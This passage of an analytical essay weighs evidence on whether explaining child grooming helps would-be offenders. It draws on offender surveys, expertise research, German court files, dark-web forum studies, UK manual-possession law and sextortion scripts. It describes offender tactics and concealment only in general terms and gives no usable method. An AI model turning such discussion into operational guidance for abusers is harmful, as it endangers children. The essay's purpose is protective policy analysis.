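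In deciding what to publish, the number of children harmed matters more than the number of men who harm them. Most men in this sample had abused one or two children and had not talked to another offender, but a typical victim was more likely to have been abused by one of the 30. Even if most offenders need no instruction, the few who do the most damage may still need it.

As a rough estimate, if the 14 men who had talked to another offender each had the average number of victims for their group, together they would have abused about 170 children, or 17 per cent of the total. That is twice their share of the men, but men who had not talked to another offender would still have abused more than four-fifths of the children.

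The true share could be very different from 17 per cent, because that figure relies on averages and the number of victims varied widely between men. Two men in the whole survey reported 100 or more victims each. The share would be much higher if both were among the seven men in the "both" group who had talked to another offender, and far lower if those seven had only two or three victims each. Smallbone and Wortley do not report victims separately for men who had and had not talked to others.

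None of this shows that advice caused the abuse. The men in the "both" group had offended for an average of 11 years, compared with 4.4 years for those who offended only within families. Someone who abuses children for 11 years has more time to meet other abusers, whether or not he learns anything from them. He may also be more committed to abuse and so more likely to seek them out. In both cases the long offending career would explain the contact, and removing the contact might not reduce the abuse.

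The order of events is also unclear. The question covered the time before a man was first charged, which could be years after he first abused a child. On average, the 30 men were 31 at their first offence and nearly 43 when they received their current sentence. Some had earlier sexual convictions, so the gap before their first charge would have been shorter, but many had plenty of time to start offending alone and meet another offender later, in which case their conversations could not explain the earlier offences.

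These men may also have resembled one another in some other way that led to both more abuse and more contact with other offenders. About 73 per cent reported being sexually abused as children, a higher proportion than in the other two groups. If some of them counted their own abuser as the other offender they had talked to, part of the association between contact and number of victims might not be due to advice.

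The 25 per cent is also only seven of the 28 men who answered, and sampling error alone means the true figure for men like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 45 per cent. Smallbone and Wortley made many comparisons between groups without adjusting for how many they made, and they describe their results as indicative rather than definitive.

About 21 of the 28 men in this group had not talked to another offender before they were first charged, so most of the worst offenders in the survey had managed without that kind of help. This is the best reply to the worry about the other seven, though we don't know whether they would have done less harm without it.

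Even if talking to other offenders did help them, a conversation is very different from a published explanation. Another offender can encourage a man, tell him that what he wants is normal, answer his questions about a particular child or introduce him to one. The 3.7 per cent who joined others were involved with people who organised sexual contact with children, so they gained access to children, which a charity's page about warning signs doesn't provide. The Queensland figures are a reason to worry about offenders helping each other, but only weak evidence about what the same men would have gained from a general explanation.

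Offenders might also get such help in prison. Over a third of the Queensland men had talked about child sexual offending with other prisoners outside treatment sessions. About 4 per cent said someone in prison had given them information about getting access to children, but the figure was 18 per cent among men who had offended both inside and outside families. Smallbone and Wortley did not ask whether the information was useful. Many of these men would have shared a wing with other child sexual offenders, because prisons commonly house them together.

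### Men who offended online

When the Queensland survey took place in 1999 and 2000, only 23 of the 169 men who admitted offending had ever used the internet. One of those 23, or about 4 per cent, had used it to contact clubs, chat groups or individuals concerned with child sexual activity. Smallbone and Wortley thought that poor education and long sentences might have kept the other men offline, and they warned that the problem might not have emerged yet. Another Australian investigation, in 1998, had already described paedophiles making extensive and highly organised use of the internet.

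Quayle, Allegro and colleagues (2012), in *Online behaviour related to child sexual abuse*, interviewed 12 men who had groomed children online, eight in the United Kingdom and four in Italy, and examined 15 further case files. The men used the internet for ordinary things such as shopping and music, and some of the services they used every day also gave them opportunities to contact children. At least some of their technical knowledge evidently came from this ordinary use.

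The eight British men had less reason to be frank than the men in Queensland. Quayle and colleagues told them in advance that any new disclosure of abuse would be reported to the child-protection authorities, which gave them a strong reason to stick to what the police already knew. All eight had also been through a treatment programme, so they had practice in explaining themselves. Quayle and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to other offenders.

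*Rapid skill acquisition and online sexual grooming of children* (2014), a study based on interviews with 14 convicted men, describes the internet as helping them acquire expertise in grooming quickly. If so, they lacked some of that expertise at the start, which counts against the idea that offenders have nothing to learn.

But reading an explanation is only one way to acquire expertise. A man can also learn by practice, approaching one child after another online and discovering what gets a reply, or he can learn from other offenders. For a would-be offender who learns mainly by practice, a general article would be a poor substitute, and it would add less the faster he learns that way.

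Contact with other offenders may also mean something different online. Quayle and colleagues describe a European project that interviewed 36 men convicted in the UK and sorted them into three types. The type described as in contact with other offenders collected and exchanged large numbers of indecent images but had little or no interest in meeting a child in person. In Queensland, by contrast, men with such contacts were concentrated in the group with the most victims. The two studies may have sampled different kinds of men, but offenders who talk to each other are not necessarily all exchanging advice on how to approach children.

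Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming*, interviewed 14 men through the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. Eight were still under investigation, one had been charged and five had convictions, so the sample extends slightly beyond convicted offenders, but the police had found all of them. The men had all called the charity's helpline or received its support, and they were not anonymous to the charity, whose staff interviewed them.

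Wefers and colleagues wanted to know why the men in their study had offended, how they had approached children, how their behaviour had developed and what might have stopped it. Their stated aims did not include finding out where the men had learned their methods. The men talked about loneliness, difficulty with intimacy, online habits that had got out of control and a feeling that the conversations were not quite real.

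One man, however, said that other adults online had encouraged him to use particular chat sites, and that this eventually led to his communicating with minors. If his account is right, this may be a real case of uplift, because without those people he might not have reached the children he did. They gave him encouragement and a place to go, neither of which he would have got from general descriptions of grooming.

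Three studies with 12 to 14 men each can't show how common any of this is. They also can't describe the online communities that offenders use now, which need separate evidence. They are useful because they show ways that help can reach an offender, most of which a questionnaire from 1999 could not have covered.

### The men who never offended

Every study described here recruited people because they had abused a child or because the authorities suspected them of it. These men knew enough to offend, so the studies can't show whether a lack of knowledge stops other people. Better questions or more honest answers would not remove this limitation.

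The surveys are good evidence that many offenders managed without instruction, but much weaker evidence that no would-be offender is held back by the lack of it. A man who wanted to abuse a child but never did because he had no idea how to go about it would not appear in the Queensland survey, and he is the person to whom an explanation might make the most difference.

Most of the Queensland offenders first abused a child well into adulthood. Smallbone and Wortley suspect that they often began because their situation changed, such as by gaining easy access to a child, rather than because they developed a sudden new desire. It seems even less likely that they began because they learned that children like attention. But Smallbone and Wortley did not ask the men directly about the part their circumstances had played, so their explanation is an inference from the men's ages, criminal records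 and relationships to their victims.

Researchers could do better by asking offenders where they got their ideas, and whether they got them before or after their first offence, with specific questions like those that worked for Pruitt and colleagues. They could also ask people who had felt tempted to abuse a child, but never did, what stopped them. Conscience, fear of prison and lack of opportunity are plausible answers. Not knowing how seems less likely, because most of the early conduct is ordinary, but if many people gave that answer, explaining grooming would be riskier than the surveys of offenders suggest.

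## Is grooming a skill that has to be learned?

A would-be offender can be held back by not knowing how to groom a child only if grooming has to be learned. One reason to think it doesn't is that it seems "intuitive and low-skill". People who say this could mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

They could mean that beginners succeed without training. To check this, we would need to know how often first attempts lead to abuse, including failed attempts in the count. Studies of convicted offenders miss most of the failures, because a man who tried to befriend a child and gave up has usually not been charged.

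They could also mean that practice helps little, so a man's tenth attempt is no more likely to succeed than his first. Following the same men over time would provide the best evidence.

Or they could mean that grooming draws on ordinary social abilities, such as getting on with children and being pleasant to their parents. Grooming's resemblance to kindness supports this, but strong evidence would have to show that people who have never groomed anyone already have the necessary abilities.

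One of these claims can be true while another is false. Almost anyone can make a friend laugh without training, but comedians still get better over the years. People also spend their whole childhood acquiring ordinary social ability, which seems low-skill only because nearly everyone has it.

"Intuitive" is also misleading, because fast and effortless decisions can come from long practice. Chopin, Paquette and Beauregard (2021) describe a dispute among criminologists in *Is There an "Expert" Stranger Rapist?* Some take the lack of planning in most crimes as evidence that crime needs no special skill. Others reply that experienced offenders can judge a situation so quickly that they don't need to plan. An offender who says the abuse "just happened" could therefore be a beginner or very practised.

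### The case that some offenders become experts

In 1999, the psychologist Tony Ward made the main argument for seeing grooming as a skill. Treatment programmes mostly focus on what sexual offenders lack, such as control over their emotions. Ward thought this approach overlooked what some offenders are good at, though he did not reject it.

*Experts in rape*, Ó Ciardha's review of the evidence for this theory, sets out Ward's reasons. Most sexual offenders evade capture, many offend for years, and they often know a lot about the kind of people they offend against. Ward concluded that offenders range from novice to expert. On this view, an expert has mental scripts for offending and many real examples, so he can assess a situation and make decisions quickly. A novice's knowledge is patchier, and he has no past cases for comparison.

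Evading capture is weak evidence of skill. Children often tell nobody, so even a clumsy offender can go undetected for years. Chopin and colleagues cite research that links evading police after sexual crimes more strongly to the circumstances of the crime, failed investigations and luck than to the offender's precautions. A long history of offending therefore doesn't by itself show that an offender has become more skilled.

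Ward also suggested that a man could acquire expertise without committing an offence, by rehearsing in sexual fantasy, learning from other offenders, taking ideas from films, literature or pornography, or drawing on his own experience of being abused. A general explanation of grooming would presumably belong with the films and literature. But if people can learn grooming from those, a would-be offender already has decades of novels, television dramas and news reports about abuse to learn from.

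A decade later, Bourke looked for such experts among men who had abused children. For *A Preliminary Descriptive Model of Expertise Related Competence in Child Sexual Offending* (2009), a doctoral thesis that Ward helped to supervise, Bourke interviewed 47 men in rehabilitation units in New Zealand prisons about their offences and their lives before and afterwards. Bourke analysed the interviews using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build a model from what people tell them instead of testing one they already have. The men ranged from novice to expert in their knowledge and the quality of their decisions.

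Bourke, Ward and Rose then published a model of this kind in *Expertise and sexual offending* (2012), which appears to rest on the same interviews. They described some offenders as competent at selecting and manipulating victims, making decisions and avoiding detection. They also argued that repeated sexual fantasy could serve as practice. Chopin and colleagues add pornography and contact with other offenders to the proposed sources of learning, and report that expert abusers drew on their own abuse in childhood. None of these sources is a neutral explanation written for parents.

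The interviews are good evidence that some men describe their offending in a more organised way than others, but much weaker evidence that the organised men succeeded more often or that practice had made them organised. Bourke analysed the interviews using the general principles of expertise, so it isn't surprising that the men ended up on a scale from novice to expert. The men were also in treatment, which can lead a man to describe himself as more calculating than he was.

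*Expertise and child sex offenders* (Fortune, Bourke and Ward, 2015) develops the theory further by linking it to research on how offenders regulate their own behaviour. It describes a view of crime in which an offender's success depends on learning and experience. If that view is right, practised offenders can do some things that beginners can't, and the important question is whether beginners could learn to do them by reading.

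### Comparing serial offenders with beginners

If practice makes offenders more skilled, serial offenders should do things that first-time offenders don't. Most studies that have looked for this difference concern the rape of adults, often by strangers. Grooming is very different, because the offender may spend months getting to know a child and the family.

Ó Ciardha found that the results of these studies were mixed. In one, serial rapists seemed more sophisticated than men with a single known offence, but more of them had attacked strangers, which could explain the difference. In another, most of the behaviours compared did not differ significantly. In a third, rapists who took a particular precaution against leaving evidence were almost four times as likely to have earlier convictions for sexual offences, but they were also three times as likely to have convictions for robbery, so they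 may have learned caution from crime in general.

Researchers have also checked whether serial rapists become more consistent, as someone settling into a routine might. Of nine men with five or more known rapes each, seven were more consistent in their last two offences than in their first two. If each man had been equally likely to become more or less consistent, seven or more of the nine would have become more consistent about 9 per cent of the time. Ó Ciardha seems right to call this extremely tentative support for growing expertise.

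One older study included crimes by men the police had not caught. If skilled offenders escape arrest, studies of prisoners miss them, and unsolved crimes should show more expertise. Across 612 crimes, the unsolved offences closely resembled those of known serial rapists, with no clear sign of greater expertise. This is only mildly reassuring about grooming, because most of the unsolved cases were attacks by strangers, and abusers nobody has reported would not be in police records.

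Overall, Ó Ciardha found "very little evidence" of specialised expertise among experienced offenders against adults, but hardly anyone had specifically looked for it. Ó Ciardha still saw no clear reason to assume that sexual offending differs from other repeated behaviour, in which some people become more expert than others.

In a later, more direct test, *The role of criminal expertise in serial sexual offending* (Reale, Beauregard and Chopin, 2021) compared 83 offences by serial offenders with 322 by people who had no criminal history. A few behaviours distinguished the serial offenders, but these suggested some general competence in violent crime rather than a special ability to avoid detection. Some of the people with no criminal history may have offended before without being caught, so the comparison may understate the difference between experienced and first-time offenders.

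Chopin and colleagues studied 1,551 solved rapes by strangers in France. Offenders whose conduct looked expert in other ways were more likely to take steps to avoid being identified, which suggests that different kinds of competence tend to go together. But the study measured expertise by the conduct itself, so it can't show whether the men had learned it or had always been careful people.

Even a clear difference between serial and first-time offenders would not prove that practice helps, because the less able offenders may simply drop out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of would-be offenders succeed in 20 per cent of their attempts and the other half in 60 per cent, and that none of them ever improves. Then 40 per cent of first attempts succeed. If everyone who fails gives up, three-quarters of those who try again come from the more successful half, and 50 per cent of second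 attempts succeed.

It is therefore unproven whether practice adds much. Some offenders probably do get better at grooming, as people do at other social activities. But most of the Queensland men had abused only one or two children, so they had few chances to practise on someone new.

### How many online offenders build a relationship

Online conversations leave a record, so researchers don't have to rely on offenders' memories of what they did. Some online offenders hardly groom at all, in the sense of building trust.

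Kloess and colleagues, in *Offense Processes of Online Sexual Grooming and Abuse of Children* (2017), analysed 29 transcripts from the cases of five men who had communicated with children aged 11 to 15. Only two of the men used any aspect of grooming. Most of the other three men's conversations became sexual early and had no features of grooming. *Online child sexual offenders language use in real time chats* (2021), a paper from the Australian Institute of Criminology, cites this study and notes that grooming may play no part in some online offending.

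Five men are too few to give a reliable proportion, and a larger study suggests the opposite. In *Online groomer typology scheme*, Van Gijn-Grosvenor and Lamb examined 101 conversations between convicted offenders and adult volunteers posing as minors. They grouped the offenders by behaviour and set one man aside as an outlier because he was the only one who built no rapport. But the sample included only men who had groomed someone they believed to be a minor in the hope of meeting in person, so the researchers had already largely selected for rapport.

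Offenders' goals probably explain part of the variation. In *Internet Sexual Solicitation of Children*, Dehart, Dwyer and colleagues (2017) divided 200 offenders who were communicating with undercover officers into four groups: men who wanted only sexual contact online, men who tried to arrange meetings, men who did both, and men who wanted to pay. A man who offers money may see no reason to spend weeks building a friendship.

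The answer also depends on how grooming is defined. *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents* uses "cybergrooming" only for cases in which the offender systematically builds a relationship, and treats one-off sexual approaches as solicitation. By that definition, every online groomer builds a relationship, because the men who don't are counted under solicitation.

The largest set of real cases comes from German court files. Moosburner (2026), a psychologist at a German criminology research centre, presented an analysis of 303 files from cases decided in 2019 and 2020, covering 322 offenders and 511 victims under 14. About 60 per cent of the offenders whose age was known had built trust with a child. The files recorded no trust-building by more than a third of the adults.

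The German files are especially useful here because they include 131 offenders aged 17 or younger, the closest this research comes to a large group of beginners. Their average age was about 15, and only 7.6 per cent had previous convictions, compared with 34.2 per cent of the adults.

| In the German court files | Adult offenders | Teenage offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders who built trust | 64.7% | 53.4% |
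| Offenders who used secrecy | 29.9% | 13.0% |
| Offenders who took steps to avoid risk | 31.6% | 14.5% |
| Victims with whom they planned a meeting | 40.1% | 34.5% |
| Victims they met in person | 10% | 9.4% |
| Victims they physically abused | 8.7% | 5.4% |

The teenagers were almost as good as the adults at building trust, and they met almost the same proportion of their victims. In both groups, offenders met about a quarter as many victims as they had planned to. This is fairly good evidence that offenders can succeed without long experience. It's not conclusive, because a 15-year-old may find it easier to befriend a 12-year-old than a 30-year-old man would. The teenagers could also have picked up ideas online, and the files don't show whether they did.

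The teenagers differed most from the adults in how much they hid what they were doing. The adults were more than twice as likely to use secrecy or take steps to avoid risk. Moosburner describes the teenagers as more direct and more willing to take risks, which could mean that they knew less about concealment or cared less about it.

Everyone in those files had been caught, so Moosburner also reported an anonymous online survey of 9,310 people, designed to reach German-speaking men whom the police might not know about. Of the respondents, 191 (about 2 per cent) said they had chatted with people they believed to be children or teenagers, asked for sexual content, and kept up contact to exchange it. About two-thirds of them had arranged a meeting at least occasionally, and they reported that 97 per cent of these meetings took place.

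The sharp contrast with the court files could mean that men who escape the police are far more competent than those who don't, which would support Ward. But more than half of the men had been in contact with 14- to 17-year-olds, who may be easier to meet than the younger children in the files. The survey also counted only men who had kept up contact, which excludes anyone whose approaches failed. And because the behaviour is so rare, even a small share of false answers could distort the result. If one respondent in a hundred had ticked yes to everything as a joke, they would make up about half of the 191.

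The same survey gives some support to the idea that grooming draws on ordinary social ability. More than 70 per cent of the men in each group, those who reported grooming and those who did not, were in a romantic relationship. The groups differed only slightly or moderately in loneliness and self-esteem, but much more in sexual interest in children, antisocial traits and emotional identification with children. So the men who reported grooming were mostly not distinguished by an inability to form relationships with adults. Wefers and colleagues propose that one route into online grooming starts with a search for social connection, and a man who takes that route would presumably talk at first as he does to anyone else.

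Offenders who are direct from the start have little use for an explanation of how others build trust, although some may be direct because they don't know any other way, and would do more harm if they did. None of these studies asked the men whether they had chosen the direct approach or knew no other. The evidence from the German teenagers is mildly reassuring, since most offenders young enough to lack experience had still worked out how to build trust.

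### What practice can teach that reading can't

If Ward is right that some offenders become experts, an explanation of grooming helps a would-be offender only if he can gain some of that expertise by reading.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people need two things to develop skilled intuition: surroundings regular enough for the same cues to predict the same outcomes, and enough opportunity to practise and get feedback. Ó Ciardha applies this to sexual offending and suggests that the behaviour of someone the offender knows well is more predictable than that of a stranger.

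By the same reasoning, a man who sees the same child every week could become good at predicting how that child will react. But he would mostly be learning about that child, and some of what he learned would be useless with another. He couldn't write it down in a form that would help a stranger much, and a general account leaves it out. *Unraveling the Complexities of Offender Strategies as Part of Online Sexual Grooming* (2026), a systematic review of 12 articles, describes offenders' strategies as highly adaptive and individualised, so a reader would still have to fit a general account to a particular child.

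Burglary is a helpful comparison. Chopin and colleagues describe an experiment in which experienced teenage burglars remembered features of houses and their surroundings more efficiently and automatically than other offenders, students or police officers did. The police officers presumably knew a lot about burglary from reports and investigations, but that had not taught them to look at a house as a burglar does. The experiment tested memory rather than success at burglary, and it didn't test what anyone had learned from reading. Still, the result is what we'd expect if much of the skill comes from practice.

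There is a good objection to this in the same research. Chopin and colleagues note that novices, unlike experts, need explicit instruction. If so, written advice might help beginners most, and the main concern would be readers who have never offended.

A man who wants a child to like him has known roughly how to make people like him since he was at school. He may do it badly, but general advice to be attentive and patient won't fix that, any more than it makes a shy person charming. Explaining grooming tactics would be a serious problem if grooming began with something unfamiliar, as flying a plane or culturing cells does. A beginner in a laboratory can't guess the next step and may need someone to tell him.

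Reading could also raise a man's confidence without improving his skill. Ó Ciardha argues that fantasy and pornography can do this because imagined victims, unlike real people, always respond as the offender expects. Overconfidence might get him caught sooner, but he could seriously harm a child first, so an explanation that only encouraged him to try could still provide uplift. A page written to help adults notice him seems unlikely to encourage him, and another offender seems much more likely to.

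A beginner can use some information as soon as he has read it, like the combination of a safe. Publishing explanations of grooming therefore can't be defended solely on the grounds that grooming takes either so little skill that there is nothing to teach or so much that nobody can learn it from a page.

Winning a child's trust doesn't seem to require much information of this kind, but concealment might. The German teenagers fell furthest behind the adults in concealment. In *Geeks and Newbies*, Chopin, Paquette and Fortin (2023) studied 199 men involved in online sexual offences against children. They found that, among the men who used technology to avoid the police, some built on knowledge they already had and others had learned from earlier dealings with the courts. Both groups could apply something they had learned elsewhere, which is much harder to do with a feel for how one particular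 child will react.

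## Manuals, forums and shared scripts: do offenders seek instruction?

Some offenders write guidance on abusing children, some pass it on and some ask for it. This is the best objection to the view that offenders have nothing to learn, because nobody would bother to write instructions for people who already knew everything they needed. The Queensland survey can't resolve this objection, since few of the men surveyed had ever used the internet, where offenders can now trade advice with strangers.

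The objection assumes that people who ask for instruction lack knowledge and that instruction gives it to them. Either assumption could be wrong, because a man who joins a group of offenders may want company or reassurance more than advice, and the advice he gets may be useless.

### What members of offender communities want

Many of these communities use the dark web, a part of the internet reachable only with software that hides users' identities. The forums are illegal and often closed to outsiders, so researchers have trouble getting access and have done few studies.

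Kloess and van der Bruggen (2021), in *Trust and Relationship Development Among Users in Dark Web Child Sexual Exploitation*, reviewed 21 studies of online communities, some about other kinds of crime. On one message board for people with a sexual interest in boys, 63 per cent of posts were social and didn't mention that interest. Just over a fifth defended sexual relationships with children or the beliefs behind them. If those categories didn't overlap, at most 17 per cent of posts were about anything else, including advice.

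That board was on the open internet, where anyone asking for help with a crime risked attracting the police. None of the psychological studies in the review used data from the dark web, and most date from 1999 to 2015. Kloess and van der Bruggen also found that members of some communities advise each other on approaching children, keeping them silent and avoiding detection, but the review gives no figure for how much of this advice they exchange.

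Better evidence now comes from the dark web itself. According to Leiden University's *Data analysis of dark web forums* (2023), Madeleine van der Bruggen studied six forums with a total of more than 600,000 active users and found that most users download images of abuse without communicating. In her thesis, *Child sexual abuse material networks on the darkweb* (2023), she sorted the members of four forums by how they posted. The largest group, 58.8 per cent of members, wrote an average of two posts each. The smallest, 0.8 per cent, helped to run the forums and wrote an average of 1,636.

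Those averages imply that the people running the forums wrote about 11 times as many posts as the largest group combined. A count of posts therefore mostly shows what a small core of members talk about, and it leaves out any quiet member who came for advice and read it without asking.

The instruction van der Bruggen found throughout the forums was technical. Experienced members continually tutor newcomers in how to take part without being identified. Members also discuss politics and the media, and some work to gain status, so she describes the forums as social communities as well as criminal marketplaces.

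People understandably ask for help with what ordinary life hasn't taught them, such as how to hide from a police investigation. However, these forums exist mainly for exchanging images, a crime that requires technical security but no contact with a child, so their members' questions are a poor guide to what a man planning to groom a child would ask.

A figure from a commercial source seems to show the same interest in security. Resolver's *New approaches needed to proactively protect children* reports that 56.8 per cent of the discussion the company observed on known offender forums was about new tools for evading detection. The only other categories, social media platforms and direct messaging, made up the rest. There was no category for friendship, justification or advice about children, so the figures can't show how much members talked about them.

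*Characteristics and Behaviors of Anonymous Users of Dark Web Platforms* (Woodhams, Kloess and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to filling a gap left by the prison surveys, because it covers suspects whom the police had not yet identified. The researchers analysed what 53 anonymous people wrote between 2014 and 2016 on forums and chat services that a British police force was watching. Seventeen (32 per cent) said they were there for images of abuse, and 12 (23 per cent) said they wanted to talk to like-minded people. Twelve also posted about security and avoiding detection.

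Suspects advised one another on finding victims and on methods of abuse, but Woodhams and colleagues do not report how many did so. The researchers could record only what people wrote, so these figures are minimums. There was evidence, often the suspect's own word, that 34 of the 53 had abused a child in person. These suspects already knew how to begin, but the data can't show whether they had learned it earlier from such a community.

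The quality of the advice is also doubtful. Woodhams and colleagues thought that some suspects who gave it were posturing, and six suspects questioned whether abuse that others described was even feasible. A beginner would have trouble telling an experienced offender from a fantasist. (The police had picked out these 53 partly because of what they disclosed, so they may have been more boastful than most members, or more dangerous.)

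Offenders can also learn from each other without asking for advice. *Unravelling the dynamics of child sexual exploitation material circulation*, a study of a forum that Brazilian police tracked from 2014 to 2016, reports that members exchanged accounts of their abuse as well as images. A reader might pick up a method from such an account even if the writer only meant to boast.

British officials consider the forums more harmful than the academic studies do. In its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the UK government cites the National Assessment Centre's finding that networking between offenders almost certainly underpins the vast majority of online child sexual abuse. It adds that forums give people new to offending the resources to go further, and that members have shared victims' contact details. The factsheet doesn't include the data behind these judgements. The contact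 details are important because a way to reach a child who has already been abused helps an offender far more than advice could, whether or not he knows how to groom.

People attracted to children may also join a community or ask strangers for help because they don't want to offend. *Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration*, a systematic review, describes a peer-support forum with more than 4,700 members who report that they live without offending. Researchers who analysed 326 of the forum's posts found that people mainly discussed accepting their attraction, coping with risky situations and finding substitutes.

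### The British offence of possessing a manual

The UK has a specific offence for written guidance on abusing children. The Ministry of Justice's *Fact sheet* (2015) says that the National Crime Agency's child-protection command had alerted the government to material containing practical advice on how to abuse them. The ministry believed that publishing this material was already illegal and that using it to help another offender could be, but that simply having it was not.

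Section 69 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 closed that gap in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. It bans possession of "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually", with a maximum sentence of three years. According to the official explanatory notes, *Section 69 and Schedule 3*, an item can be an electronic document. The notes also list three defences. A person can defend themselves by showing that they had a legitimate reason for having the item, that they had not looked at it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or that someone sent it unasked and they did not keep it unreasonably long. The Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to any prosecution.

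The offence depends on what the material contains. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the guidance works, that its owner meant to use it or that he couldn't have found the same advice elsewhere. Parliament had good reasons to legislate without measuring how much such material helps offenders, since it has almost no legitimate use and its owner may well be dangerous. But the law is evidence only that officials found the material and feared it, not that anyone had shown it makes abuse more likely.

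On an ordinary reading, section 69 doesn't apply to a charity's page about warning signs, because the page gives advice on preventing abuse. Someone who trains police officers might hold more detailed material and rely on the defence of having a legitimate reason. A jury would decide on the facts whether that defence applied. The ministry's examples of people with such a reason include police, prosecutors and people who handle complaints about online content, but not people who are simply curious.

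Prosecutors have used the offence sparingly. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions for possession of a paedophile manual* lists 103 charges that reached a first hearing between 2016 and 2021. There were 10 in the first year and 30 in 2018, the peak. The figures count offences rather than defendants and don't show how many led to convictions.

More people may have such material than the 103 charges suggest, because police have to find it first, and an offender who also has indecent images of children can face a longer sentence for those. The charges also don't show how many people learned to abuse from a manual.

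In February 2025 the government promised, in the Home Office's *Britain's leading the way protecting children from online predators*, to extend the 2015 offence to cover AI manuals that "teach people how to use AI to sexually abuse children". Parliament passed a narrower measure, section 75 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which extends the offence to guidance about creating child sexual abuse images, including images made with AI.

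The old definition left out "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs but may be computer-generated. According to the government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered in 2023 that offenders were sharing guides to making such images with AI. The 2015 offence already seems to cover guidance on using AI to groom a child, because it applies to advice on abusing children by any means.

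The extension and two related offences were not yet in force in late August 2026. Under section 255 of the Act, they take effect only on a date that the government sets by regulations. The first offence, in section 76, is a similar possession offence for Scotland, which section 69 does not cover. The second, in section 77, carries up to ten years in prison for people who run or moderate online services in order to facilitate child sexual abuse.

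The guides to making images are a more convincing example of instruction helping offenders than anything known about grooming manuals. Adapting an AI model is a technical procedure that most people couldn't work out from everyday experience, and a reader can follow the steps on a computer without winning anyone's trust.

### Financial sextortion and its scripts

Financial sextortion is the clearest case of offenders spreading a crime against children by sharing instructions. A criminal pretends to be a young person, persuades a teenager (usually a boy) to send an intimate photograph, and then threatens to show it to the teenager's family and friends unless the victim pays.

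Raffile, Goldenberg and colleagues (2024) investigated the financial sextortion of minors in *A Digital Pandemic*, a report for the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American organisation that studies threats that spread online. They link nearly all of it to a loose network of West African fraudsters, mostly in Nigeria, and connect at least 21 suicides of young people to the wider surge in cases. They found that members of the network openly shared scripts and instructional videos on mainstream websites, and they call a tenfold rise in cases over 18 months "a direct result" of this sharing.

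There is strong evidence that criminals used the scripts. Victims in several countries reported receiving the same threats word for word, the wording matched scripts in circulation, and documents from an American prosecution showed the same material being used against minors. The scripts had been viewed more than half a million times, and people commenting on the videos asked for copies. Some of those views may have come from victims, journalists or curious people, but the identical messages would be very hard to explain without copying.

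The evidence that the scripts caused the surge is weaker. Raffile and colleagues note that the most popular scripts had been public since 2021, while the 18-month period they describe began around the middle of 2022. The delay could mean that the method spread gradually from one fraudster to the next, or that the rise had another cause, such as fraudsters discovering that teenage boys pay quickly.

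Some of the rise may also reflect better reporting. American agencies issued a national alert about the crime, and in early 2023 one platform introduced a separate category for reporting it. Either could have increased the number of recorded cases even if the crime itself had not become more common.

Raffile and colleagues use a misleading comparison to show the scale of sextortion. They compare a 2018 survey, in which 5 per cent of American teenagers said they had been victims, with a 2023 survey, in which 51 per cent of teenagers and young adults said that they or their friends had been caught in such a scam. Because the later survey also asked about friends, a single victim with ten friends could produce 11 positive answers.

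To show that the scripts helped, we would also need to know what the same criminals would have done without them. Many belonged to a network with long experience of romance scams and other online fraud, and some could presumably have written their own threats. The shared videos may have helped them more by showing that the crime existed and paid well than by supplying the words. If so, removing the scripts after the idea had spread would achieve less than preventing them from circulating.

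Later reports confirm that the problem is large but don't settle its cause. *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), by the American child-protection organisation Thorn, searched more than 15 million reports made to a national tip line between 2020 and 2023 for sextortion of minors. In the last year of data, the tip line received an average of 812 sextortion reports a week, or about 42,000 a year. WeProtect's *A web of deceit* (2024) attributes the rise to the same network, but its source is the institute's investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

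Websites remove scripts at different times, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could check whether attacks using a particular wording fell after its removal, and whether total attacks fell too or criminals changed the wording. No one has done this yet. The scripts probably helped the crime spread, given that so many offenders copied them exactly, but nobody knows how much of the surge would have happened anyway.

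### Why grooming is harder to copy

Even if scripts caused most of the sextortion surge, it wouldn't follow that explanations of grooming help would-be offenders. People who commit financial sextortion want money, and many may have had no interest in children until they learned that teenagers were profitable victims. The chance that such a person would have harmed a child without the script could have been close to zero, so the uplift from the script could be very large.

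A general explanation of grooming could only help a man act on a motive he already has, whereas a video of someone showing off his earnings can give a fraudster a motive.

Sextortion also follows much the same procedure with every victim, and it can be completed within hours. Raffile and colleagues cite one platform's internal data, in which 31 per cent of teenagers approached by these criminals eventually sent a compromising photograph. At that rate, a criminal could get many photographs by contacting enough strangers, without knowing anything about the individual children. A man who grooms the child of people he knows may instead spend months adapting to one family, which he could not do with a fixed set of messages.

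Failure has much more serious consequences for an abusive coach than for a fraudster abroad. The fraudster can try another teenager within a minute of being blocked, so a script that usually fails is still useful to him. A coach who alarms a child's mother may lose his position and draw police attention, so relying on a stranger's instructions would be a serious risk.

The contrast is weaker for some online offenders, who contact many children, quickly bring up sex and move on when a child doesn't reply. Their conduct is much closer to sextortion, and messages that had worked on other children could help them substantially. This is a good reason to keep such messages out of circulation, but not to avoid telling parents that offenders behave this way.

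Raffile and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call on websites to take down the scripts, but they also explain to parents how the crime works and urge them to talk to their children about it. Even a general explanation of sextortion carries some risk, because it might give the idea to a fraudster who had never heard of it. That risk is much smaller for grooming, because a man who wants to abuse a child can think of befriending one without reading a charity's explanation.

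### What the demand for instruction proves

Some offenders ask for guidance, which shows that they feel they lack something. We should therefore reject the claim that would-be offenders have nothing to learn from anyone. But their requests don't show that instruction makes them more successful, since people also seek instruction that doesn't work.

Demand for a product is better evidence that it works when buyers can quickly find out whether it does. A sextortion criminal knows within hours whether a script has brought in money, and he has good reason to drop one that hasn't. Criminals were still using scripts from 2021 more than two years later, which suggests that the scripts work well enough to keep.

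Someone who follows written advice on grooming gets much less feedback. If a child comes to trust him after several months, he can't tell whether the advice helped or whether the child would have trusted any adult who was kind and often around. He also can't ask for proof that the writer has done what he describes. So bad advice could circulate for years, and offenders would keep asking for it.

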